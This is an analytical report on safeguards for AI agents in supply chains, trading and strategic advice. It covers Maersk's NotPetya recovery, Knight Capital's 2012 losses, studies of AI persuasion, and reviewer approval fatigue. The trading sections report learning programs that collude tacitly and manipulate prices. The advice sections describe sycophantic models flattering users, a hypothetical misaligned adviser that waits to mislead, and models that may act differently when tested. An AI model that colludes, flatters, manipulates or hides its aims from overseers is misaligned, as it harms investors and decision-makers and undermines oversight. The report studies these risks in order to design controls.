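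shortfall = daily sales × (days to recover − days of stock)

If the medical supplier has six days of stock and takes nine days to recover, as Maersk did with its Active Directory, it will be short by 40,000 × (9 − 6) = 120,000 units. If it takes 13 days, as Maersk did with its global applications, it will be short by 280,000 units.

The supplier could close the nine-day gap by holding 120,000 more units. It could also shorten the recovery, since each day saved is worth 40,000 units. Powell recommends aiming to restore Active Directory within 24 hours, and a tested offline backup probably costs much less than the extra medicine.

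An alternative manufacturer that delivers 20,000 units a day from the fourth day would also supply 120,000 by the end of the ninth. But the second source must not fail at the same time as the first. NotPetya hit FedEx as well as Maersk, so a customer who switched from one to the other might not have gained much. The supplier should also test whether its agent uses a second source sensibly. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a set of simulations for AI inventory managers, includes cases with a normal and a faster supplier.

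Stock helps only if staff can find it. During the outage, Maersk didn't know what was in its containers or where to deliver them. A European retailer that relied on Maersk for nearly all its shipments risked running out of clothes to sell. The medical supplier could print a list of its stock and locations every night, so staff could keep sending out medicine without the computers.

### What the buffer costs

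Companies buy AI for logistics partly to hold less stock. AWS says that Amazon's supply chain system saves hundreds of millions of dollars a year by finding cheaper ways to distribute products among its warehouses. Holding extra stock reduces the savings from such systems.

Suppose each of the medical supplier's units costs €10, and storage, finance and expired goods cost 20 percent of that per year. Holding 120,000 extra units would then cost €240,000 a year. If each missing unit would cost the supplier €15 in lost profit and penalties, the shortfall would cost €1.8 million. The extra stock would pay for itself if such an outage happened more than about once in seven and a half years. The supplier might reasonably hold it even if outages are much rarer, because the calculation leaves out the harm to patients.

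Better forecasts don't remove the need for this stock. A company holds some stock in case it misjudges demand, and an accurate model lets it hold less of that. It holds other stock in case its systems fail, and better forecasts don't shorten repairs. A manager who sees only the combined total may cut both.

AI can also speed up the response to a disruption. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) write that agents can detect a problem and act on it in minutes, where companies once needed days. Metzger works for SAP, which sells business software, but they accept that more autonomy does not automatically make a supply chain more resilient. An agent can find another carrier when a port closes, unless the outage that closed the port also disabled the agent.

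### Manual operation and the loss of skill

Maersk kept much of its business going without computers, with staff using Twitter, Post-It notes and WhatsApp on their own phones. Its chairman said volume fell by only 20 percent during the ten days it took to reinstall the systems, according to Supply Chain Dive. Maersk's *Interim Report Q3 2017* (2017) attributes a 2.5 percent fall in the container line's quarterly volume to the recovery. The figures are roughly consistent, since losing 20 percent of volume for ten days is about 2 percent of a quarter's volume.

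One likely reason is that staff were used to working by hand. Maersk described the shipping industry's processes that year as still largely manual and paper-based. A company that gives its ordering and routing to AI may not have staff with that experience for long. Long and colleagues expect supply chain workers to move from operating the system to planning strategy. That may be a better job, but someone who hasn't placed an order for three years may not know which manufacturer needs two days' notice or whom to call when a truck doesn't arrive.

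For the medical supplier, this skill can replace a lot of stock. If its staff can arrange a third of normal deliveries by phone, the warehouse's stock falls by about 26,667 units a day instead of 40,000, so a six-day supply lasts nine days. If they can arrange only a tenth, the supplier runs short by 84,000 units over those nine days.

Staff can keep in practice by placing some real orders themselves. At 30,000 orders a year, one in 50 would be about 12 a week. The supplier should also rehearse a full outage, with the agent switched off and staff working from the printed stock list and a paper list of phone numbers. Banks had an assistant write down phone numbers on paper after the attack had begun, but the supplier should have its list ready beforehand.

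A rehearsal also measures what share of normal deliveries the staff can arrange. The supplier can use that figure to decide how much stock to hold. It should repeat the rehearsal when experienced people leave.

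## Trading: hard limits, kill switches and market halts

Staff at a logistics company can use phone calls and paper instead of its software for a few days. A firm that trades within fractions of a second can't have people take over, because nobody can read a price and send an order that fast. If its trading program goes wrong, the firm has to rely on limits it set in advance or switch the program off.

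A high-frequency trading firm can't put its program behind an air gap, because the program needs live prices and has to send orders to an exchange. A slower trader, such as a pension fund that adjusts its holdings once a month, could have a person approve every order, and probably should.

Finance has had longer than the other four fields to learn how to govern fast automated decisions. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than 20 percent. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that used computer models to decide how much more to sell as prices fell, and their selling pushed prices down further. US exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts the following year, and later failures led to more rules. A trading firm that adopts an AI agent today therefore starts with several layers of protection that a medical supplier would have to build for itself.

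### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 shows how quickly a connected program can lose money, although no AI was involved. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets.

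Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, staff began installing new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked. That server still held Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when it filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005 and never retested Power Peg.

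The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it couldn't detect when it had bought enough. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short (sold shares it didn't own) another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million.

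Knight's $460 million loss, spread over 45 minutes, averages about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a stop after two minutes would have limited the loss to about $20 million and saved about $440 million. This estimate is rough because the final loss depended on the cost of selling off the shares, and fewer shares would probably have been cheaper to sell.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the 9:30 opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't block orders.

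The account did have a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit would have stopped the router within about a second. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would have been about $140,000.

While the router was still trading, technicians made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. The rollback failed because the old version was the faulty one, although undoing a recent change is usually a sensible response to a fault. Staff should have disconnected the router before looking for the cause.

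Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the gap. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

### The flash crash

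On 6 May 2010, US markets collapsed and recovered within minutes, although no single firm had made a mistake comparable to the one that caused Knight's losses. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was about 9 percent below the previous day's close.

Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe. A large investor wanted to protect its shares against a fall by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. The value of these contracts follows an index of 500 large US companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished selling within 20 minutes.

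The rule uses heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles to 100,000, the program sells 9,000, although no new buyer has arrived. High-frequency firms traded this way with each other that afternoon. A minimum price would have paused the program when the market was falling fastest.

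Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), blamed no single culprit in *Crash Cart* (2010). He described how traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption to other venues within minutes. Many firms then stopped trading to protect themselves. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, which outlines the regulators' joint report, notes that liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price much) disappeared and some securities traded at absurd prices.

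The E-mini stopped falling after the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds, long enough for some buyers to return. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for more standardized "deep breath mechanisms" of this kind across markets.

### Who operates each safeguard

Brokers, trading firms and exchanges now each run part of the protection.

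SEC Rule 15c3-5, which took effect in 2011, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. They must block orders that would push a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total, and catch orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the failure, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

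Since 2018, the EU law MiFID II has required firms that use algorithmic trading to test each algorithm away from the live market, monitor it in real time and have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders.

Exchanges apply price bands to individual stocks. For most large US companies, the band usually extends 5 percent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. Nobody can trade outside it, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

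US exchanges also stop trading in all shares at once if the S&P 500 falls far enough. A fall of 7 or 13 percent from the previous close stops trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day. The 7 percent halt was triggered on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Safeguard | Who operates it | What it can detect | What it misses |
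|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Broker | Orders that are too large, badly priced or repeated; totals over a cap | Bad trades within the caps; what other brokers' customers are doing |
| Testing | Trading firm | Faults that appear under the test conditions | Situations nobody tested; reactions by other firms' programs |
| Kill function | Trading firm | Nothing by itself, since a person or alarm must trigger it | Completed trades, which it can't reverse |
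| Price bands | Exchange | A sharp move in one stock | The cause of the move; slow changes |
| Market-wide halt | All the exchanges | A large fall in the whole market | Trouble in a few stocks; sharp rises |

In Knight's case, a limit on order size would have done very little, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. Knight had a price control, but it could not catch orders priced close to the market. Price bands would have helped in some stocks. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight made over half of all trades. The simplest effective protection would have been a cap on the firm's total position that automatically blocked further orders.

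A firm with an AI agent can use the same approach. Suppose the agent is allowed to send 20 orders a second, each worth up to $50,000. With only those two limits, it could buy $1 million of shares a second, or $2.7 billion in 45 minutes. If the firm added a $10 million cap on the total position, the agent would hit it after ten seconds. A 7 percent loss on that position would be $700,000.

The cap has to include orders the agent has sent that haven't been filled yet. Otherwise the agent could send $50 million of orders while its position was still zero. Knight's position limits had this gap. As with the medical supplier's purchasing agent, a separate program should check every order against the caps, so that the caps hold even if the agent reads a news story containing a prompt injection.

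### When similar agents sell together

A cap on one firm can't prevent harm that many firms cause together. If 200 funds each let an agent sell up to $20 million of shares, and all the agents react to the same headline, they can sell $4 billion within seconds without breaking any firm's limit. That is about the value of the contracts in the flash crash. If the agents also run on the same model, they may misread the headline in the same way.

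Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned central bankers in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that AI agents could amplify price swings in a crisis if they respond in the same way to the same triggers (Breeden, 2026). This would be worse if the agents' aims drifted from those their firms had set. For now, she said, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

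Some evidence suggests that AI traders would be steadier than people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a classic experiment in which people trade an asset and usually create a price bubble. The models relied more on the asset's underlying value than people do, and didn't produce the large bubbles. But their written strategies varied less than people's. Agents with similar strategies may cause fewer bubbles and still all sell at once when they share a mistake, so these results don't rule out Breeden's concern.

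The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, announced a joint study with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in *Project Logos* (2026). The study has language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The BIS plans to compare the agents with simple rule-based traders, look for what makes the agents act alike, and test ways to change their behaviour.

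### Collusion without an agreement

Traders can also harm a market by trading too little. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| What the traders do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 |
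| One holds back, the other cheats | 3,000 and 4,500 | $107.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

Both traders do better if they both hold back, but either can gain $2,250 once by cheating. If the other trader responds by competing, the cheater then earns $2,000 less in every round until they both hold back again. The threat of this punishment can keep both of them holding back. This makes the market worse for everyone else, because the price stays further from the share's real value.

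Regulators have usually assumed that people need to communicate to keep up such an arrangement. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether learning programs need to. They built a simulated market with informed traders like those in the example, noise traders who buy and sell at random, long-term investors who ignore news, and a market maker who sets the price and takes the other side of trades. In the main version, two programs played the informed traders.

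The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with a score for every action in every situation, and updated one score after each round:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, set to 0.01, and ρ is the weight on future profit, set to 0.95. A situation consisted of the last round's price, the last round's true value and the current true value. With 31 price levels, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, each table had 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 scores. The programs chose mostly at random at first, then increasingly picked the action with the highest score. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and ended a run only when no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

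The programs learned to hold back, although they couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. When there was little random trading, they earned about 10 percent more than competing traders would, which was about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could make. The researchers disturbed the price to see how the programs kept this up. The programs ignored tiny disturbances, but after larger ones they traded aggressively for a round or two, which is the punishment in the example, and then held back again. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' information, the extra profit disappeared.

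When there was a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy to show whether a program had cheated, but the programs still avoided large orders. Those orders sometimes led to big losses through bad luck, and the programs then scored them so low that they rarely placed them again. Lucky orders got scores that were too high, but the programs kept placing them, which corrected the scores. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". In both cases, the market became less liquid and its prices less accurate.

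Order limits would never catch this, because programs that hold back send smaller orders than honest competitors. A regulator who saw an order for 3,000 shares would need to know what the trader knew to work out that competition should have produced an order for 4,000.

### Would real trading programs collude?

The study's runs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round a second during US trading hours, 20 million rounds would take over three years and 50 billion about 8,500 years. Hao Yang, an economist who discussed an early version of the study at a workshop, asked whether firms train programs for that long, have enough data to do so, and trade in markets that stay the same for long enough. Yang (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, still recommended the paper.

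Dou and colleagues answer that firms don't have to learn in real time, because hedge funds already train programs in simulated markets. This addresses the training time, but not the fact that the study's programs learned together in one unchanging market. Real rivals would train separately, and one firm's program might not recognise another's threats. The effect also weakened as the number of informed traders grew.

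Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that the laboratory results should carry over to real markets because AI agents can't tell the difference. A program that uses a table of 46,500 scores can't, but a language model may well be able to, and Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests. Real markets also differ from laboratory ones, whether or not the program can tell.

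Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" and asks how there can be a secret agreement when the Wharton paper denies any agreement or intent. His point is fair as a matter of language and largely fair under current law, which is based on communication or shared intent. But a less efficient market costs investors money whether or not the word fits. Goldstein thinks regulators may need rules that don't depend on proving intent.

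The study is good evidence that simple learning programs can stop competing without anyone telling them to, but it gives little indication of how often this happens, because nobody outside the firms has data on which traders use which algorithms.

### Manipulating prices

The law already bans many kinds of manipulation. One is spoofing, in which a trader creates a false impression of demand by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can fill them. In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing that contributed to the flash crash, and he later pleaded guilty. A broker's limits can miss spoofing because each order may be an acceptable size.

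A learning program might discover profitable manipulation on its own. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave trading programs the ability to plan ahead. When good news arrived, the programs coordinated without communicating. They pushed the price above its justified level, attracted traders who follow trends, and sold to them before the price fell.

This strategy is harder to sustain than holding back, because each program is tempted to sell early once the bubble has formed. It worked best when many other traders were following trends. A surveillance team may be more likely to spot it, because the price visibly rises and falls, but would still have to distinguish it from an ordinary overreaction to news.

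### What regulators have said about AI agents

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no current risk to the whole financial system from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank's position had changed, and it was running simulations of agents selling together (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

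In June, Breeden said that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human check on every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026) described this as a shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether firms could build public goals, such as stability, into their agents' objectives.

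When the Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November, it judged that firms still made limited use of agents in the functions that matter most to the financial system, but it wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October survey of financial firms, 46 percent of those that answered in full said they had agents that could act within set restrictions. In response to another question, 22 percent reported using agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent reported using agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover all financial services, so the share for trading alone could be quite different.

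The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for firms that adopt AI. According to Business Quarter, the subjects include management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These practices should help a firm avoid a failure like Knight's. They would do less to prevent the agents of 200 well-run firms from all selling at once, because only someone with a view of the whole market could see that coming.

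### When stopping is dangerous

According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall argued in 2024 that trading algorithms need internal stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch. But a firm that uses a kill switch still owns whatever the program has bought. When Knight's router stopped, the firm held billions of dollars of positions whose value changed with the market.

Stopping halfway through a trade can increase the risk. Suppose a firm owns $100 million of shares and has sold $100 million of index futures, so a gain on one roughly offsets a loss on the other. Its agent starts to close both positions, and has bought back all the futures but sold only half the shares when someone presses the kill switch. The firm now has $50 million of unprotected shares, and a 4 percent fall in the market would cost it $2 million.

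The firm could avoid this by adding a setting between "on" and "off", in which the order-checking program rejects any order that would increase the firm's overall risk but allows orders that reduce it. The program has to assess the shares and futures together, because buying back the futures closes one position but removes the protection on the shares. Traders also need a way to place orders without the agent, such as a second broker they can phone.

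If most buyers have left the market, forcing a firm to sell its whole $50 million position immediately may push the price down so far that the firm loses more than it would by waiting. It could instead buy some protection in the futures market, if that market is still working.

Market makers have a different problem, because other people depend on them to keep trading. If every market maker's program switches off when prices fall by 3 percent, each firm protects itself, but sellers have nobody to sell to and the price falls further. Withdrawals like these made the flash crash worse. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned in November 2026 that AI agents could threaten liquidity. A market maker can reduce this risk by trading smaller amounts, with a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, before it withdraws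 completely.

A market-wide halt avoids leaving sellers without buyers, but people may rush to sell before it begins. China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016, with thresholds of 5 and 7 percent. The halts closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended them that week, partly because investors seemed to be selling faster as the market neared the thresholds. Wider thresholds, like the American ones, are less likely to be triggered on an ordinary bad day.

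A kill switch that stops only AI agents would be harder to design than a market-wide halt. Exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents, and firms often can't yet show which system started a transaction or on whose authority. The switch would also remove any agents that were buying while others sold. Until someone has tested such a switch in a simulation, a short halt for everyone is probably safer.

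Each firm can decide in advance when to stop its own program and who has the authority to do it. Knight had no written procedure for this, so its technicians spent the 45 minutes looking for the fault while the router kept trading. A better rule would let the trader on duty block all trades that add risk, without asking a manager, as soon as the firm's position passes a set figure. The firm should rehearse this during trading hours with a small real position, including the phone call to the second broker.

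## Strategic advice and human approval

A broker's software can block a trading program's order because a rule can check the order's size and price. Advice is harder to check. An AI strategic adviser may have no tools and may affect events only through a person who reads its advice and decides what to do.

Suppose the medical supplier's chief executive asks an AI system whether to buy a rival company for €40 million. The system runs in a locked room on a computer with no network connection, and an employee loads the accounts from a disk. It recommends the purchase. If that advice is bad, the supplier can lose its €40 million even though only the answer the executive asked for left the computer.

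The supplier could make the system choose from a short list of answers, like the low-bandwidth oracle, but the list would have to include "buy", so the system could still recommend a bad takeover. The executive also can't try out a takeover first, the way a laboratory can test a proposed molecule. The main safeguard left is the executive's judgement, so safety depends largely on how well people judge advice from an AI.

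### An adviser nobody dares to contradict

Sotala gives the example of a confined AI that controls a company through its advice. The advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. In one of Sotala's fictional scenarios, Google follows a strategy AI in this way, takes increasingly questionable actions that add to the company's power, and becomes too powerful for society to stop.

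Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) gives several reasons why people might stop checking such a system, including a lack of time, motivation or confidence, and a wish to avoid blame. Officials often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can hold them responsible for the result, and following an AI could protect them even better. If a decision turns out to be wrong, an executive who followed the AI's advice can point to its record, whereas one who rejected the advice has to justify doing so.

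That record may be less impressive than it looks. An adviser that is wrong one time in ten has about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of getting 20 decisions in a row right, and a company may take many years to make 20 decisions as large as a takeover. A misaligned adviser could also give good advice until bad advice served its aims, and a longer record wouldn't reveal the misalignment.

### How persuasive AI is

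Sotala's adviser relies on its reputation, but an AI can also persuade people by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

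| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The claims didn't have to be true, since people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had made things up.

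When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This decline would hardly help the medical supplier, because it would already own the rival by then.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with 14,779 British adults. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Supplying facts about the issue worked well on opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Using the opinion results to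 predict what an executive will sign would therefore be risky. The petition results may not carry over either, because signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than approving a takeover.

The AI systems in these experiments had instructions to persuade. An AI adviser normally has no such instructions, but it might still argue hard for one side if it were misaligned, if its vendor had built in a preference, or if the rival's accounts contained a prompt injection.

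The supplier can remove some of the AI's advantage by asking for a two-page memo instead of a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with two AI models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI. But executives often find the flaws in a plan by asking questions, so they might do better to put those questions to the finance director.

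### How readily people defer

People also follow bad advice when nobody is trying to persuade them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. The best-known puzzle of this type asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, not the obvious 10. Most participants could choose to consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to give confident wrong answers to about half the questions.

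In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 46 percent of the answers right. People with access to it got 71 percent right when it was correct and 32 percent when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80 percent of the time. They were more confident than people without the assistant (77 percent versus 65 percent), although half of its answers were wrong.

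Managers did poorly in a more realistic task. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 executives and managers to predict the share price of the chip-maker Nvidia a month ahead. Half could then consult ChatGPT, and the other half talked to their peers. According to *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, the ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and its forecasts got worse, while the peer group became more cautious and improved. The study covered one share over one month, and a sharp price rise would have favoured the optimists, so the result may be partly luck.

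Training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. When an AI gave wrong advice on the easier rounds, the public switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18 percent of the time and the cadets 8 percent.

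The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, although some participants may simply have been confident in their own answer. Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

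The cadets' lower error rate may come from their training, but the study can't prove it, because the cadets were also better at the practice rounds and the public had taken the test three years earlier. A short course could even do harm. In a Boston Consulting Group study reported by McGlauflin (2023), people who received 30 minutes of training on ChatGPT did worse on a business problem than those who received none, because they became overconfident.

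Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This supports Sotala's worry, since an adviser that is nearly always right gives people little practice at catching its mistakes.

### Advisers that flatter

An adviser can also fail by agreeing too readily with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also took the user's side in 51 percent of personal disputes where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

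Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. The flattering AI left people about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. In a related experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference.

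Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money or forecasting a share price. People stated which way they were leaning before some of them talked to an AI. The AI flattered them and gave 63 percent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up closer together if they talked to the AI than if they decided without it. AI users' accuracy also improved slightly on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the AI to push people further apart.

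The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a frank one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering AI with no AI. Flattering advice can be better than no advice and still be worse than frank advice. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested an AI instructed to flatter more, and its users ended up about as far apart as people who had used no AI.

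An adviser can mislead someone without saying anything false. Suppose the chief executive believes that the rival's customers will stay after the takeover and asks for examples. The AI describes five takeovers in which customers stayed. All five are real, but the executive still doesn't know how often customers leave. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that examples chosen to fit a person's theory can make even a perfectly rational person very sure of it on little evidence. In its experiment, an ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence by a small amount, 5.4 points on average. The executive should ask for every comparable takeover in the past ten years, or a random sample of them.

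A company also shouldn't choose its adviser by asking executives which one they like. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an objective AI 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly flattering one 4.47. Cheng and colleagues also found that people trusted flattering models more. The appeal of flattery may have a limit, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the extra-flattering version less than the ordinary one.

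### From the laboratory to the boardroom

None of these experiments closely resembles the decision to buy a company. The participants mostly worked alone for a few minutes on questions where a wrong answer had little consequence for them. An executive has weeks to decide and can consult a finance director and lawyers, and the board can refuse. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment closer to management, in which people play city managers and revise their forecasts after advice from an AI or a human expert, but they don't have to defend those forecasts to colleagues.

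Some of the differences suggest that the laboratory results are too pessimistic. Colleagues can spot an error that one person misses, and a €40 million price gives people a reason to check. Other differences suggest that the results are too optimistic. Shaw and Nave's puzzles had a right answer that a careful person could work out in a minute or two, whereas nobody can work out in advance whether a merger will succeed. A real adviser may also have months to learn which arguments a particular executive finds convincing.

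The experiments are good evidence that people can't be relied on to notice bad advice without help, but the supplier can't use them to work out its own board's error rate.

### Approving an agent's actions

A reviewer who approves an agent's actions has much the same job as an executive with an adviser, because the agent recommends a step and the reviewer decides whether to allow it. The main difference is that a reviewer might see hundreds of recommendations a day, while an executive might consider one a month.

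Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of these requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

The 93 percent approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. A careful reviewer who rejects all 50 and, to be safe, 20 harmless ones approves 93 percent. So does a careless reviewer who rejects 70 at random and catches only three or four of the harmful ones.

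A company can test how well a reviewer catches bad requests by planting some and counting how many the reviewer rejects. The program that carries out approved actions must identify the planted requests and block them, even if the reviewer approves them.

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each approval request needs 8 hours and 20 minutes, without a break, to get through 1,000 of them. An agent could produce that many in minutes. If a company wants a person to approve every request, it must slow the agent down, hire more reviewers or let them spend less than 30 seconds on each.

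Anthropic reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84 percent by putting it in a sandbox. There, the agent can read files and change those in its own workspace without asking, but it has no network access by default. The same reduction would leave the reviewer with 160 requests, or 80 minutes of work. A purchasing agent would probably benefit less, since more of its actions affect other companies.

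Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. That can work when a programmer can undo a bad edit, but not when a payment has already left the bank. Watching for trouble also requires a user who understands what the agent is doing. Anthropic doesn't expect ordinary office workers to judge computer commands, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead.

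### Asking for fewer and better decisions

The simplest improvement is to ask for approval only when a step can't be undone. If 20 of the 1,000 actions are irreversible, a reviewer with the same 8 hours and 20 minutes can spend 25 minutes on each. Anthropic cut approval requests by 84 percent but hasn't published evidence that people judged the remaining ones better. A separate program should select the actions that need approval, because an agent that wrongly classifies a deletion as safe may also wrongly classify it as reversible.

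A reviewer can also approve a whole plan. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes Plan Mode, in which Claude Code presents all its intended steps and the user can edit them before it carries them out. Anthropic finds that users tend to want to judge the plan as a whole, but gives no figures for how many bad plans they catch.

A plan can omit important details. "Contact manufacturers about late deliveries" sounds harmless, but an email sent under that plan could reveal the medical supplier's confidential prices. The plan should therefore specify which manufacturers the agent may contact and what information it may share. The program that carries out the plan should enforce those limits and refer any action outside them back to the reviewer.

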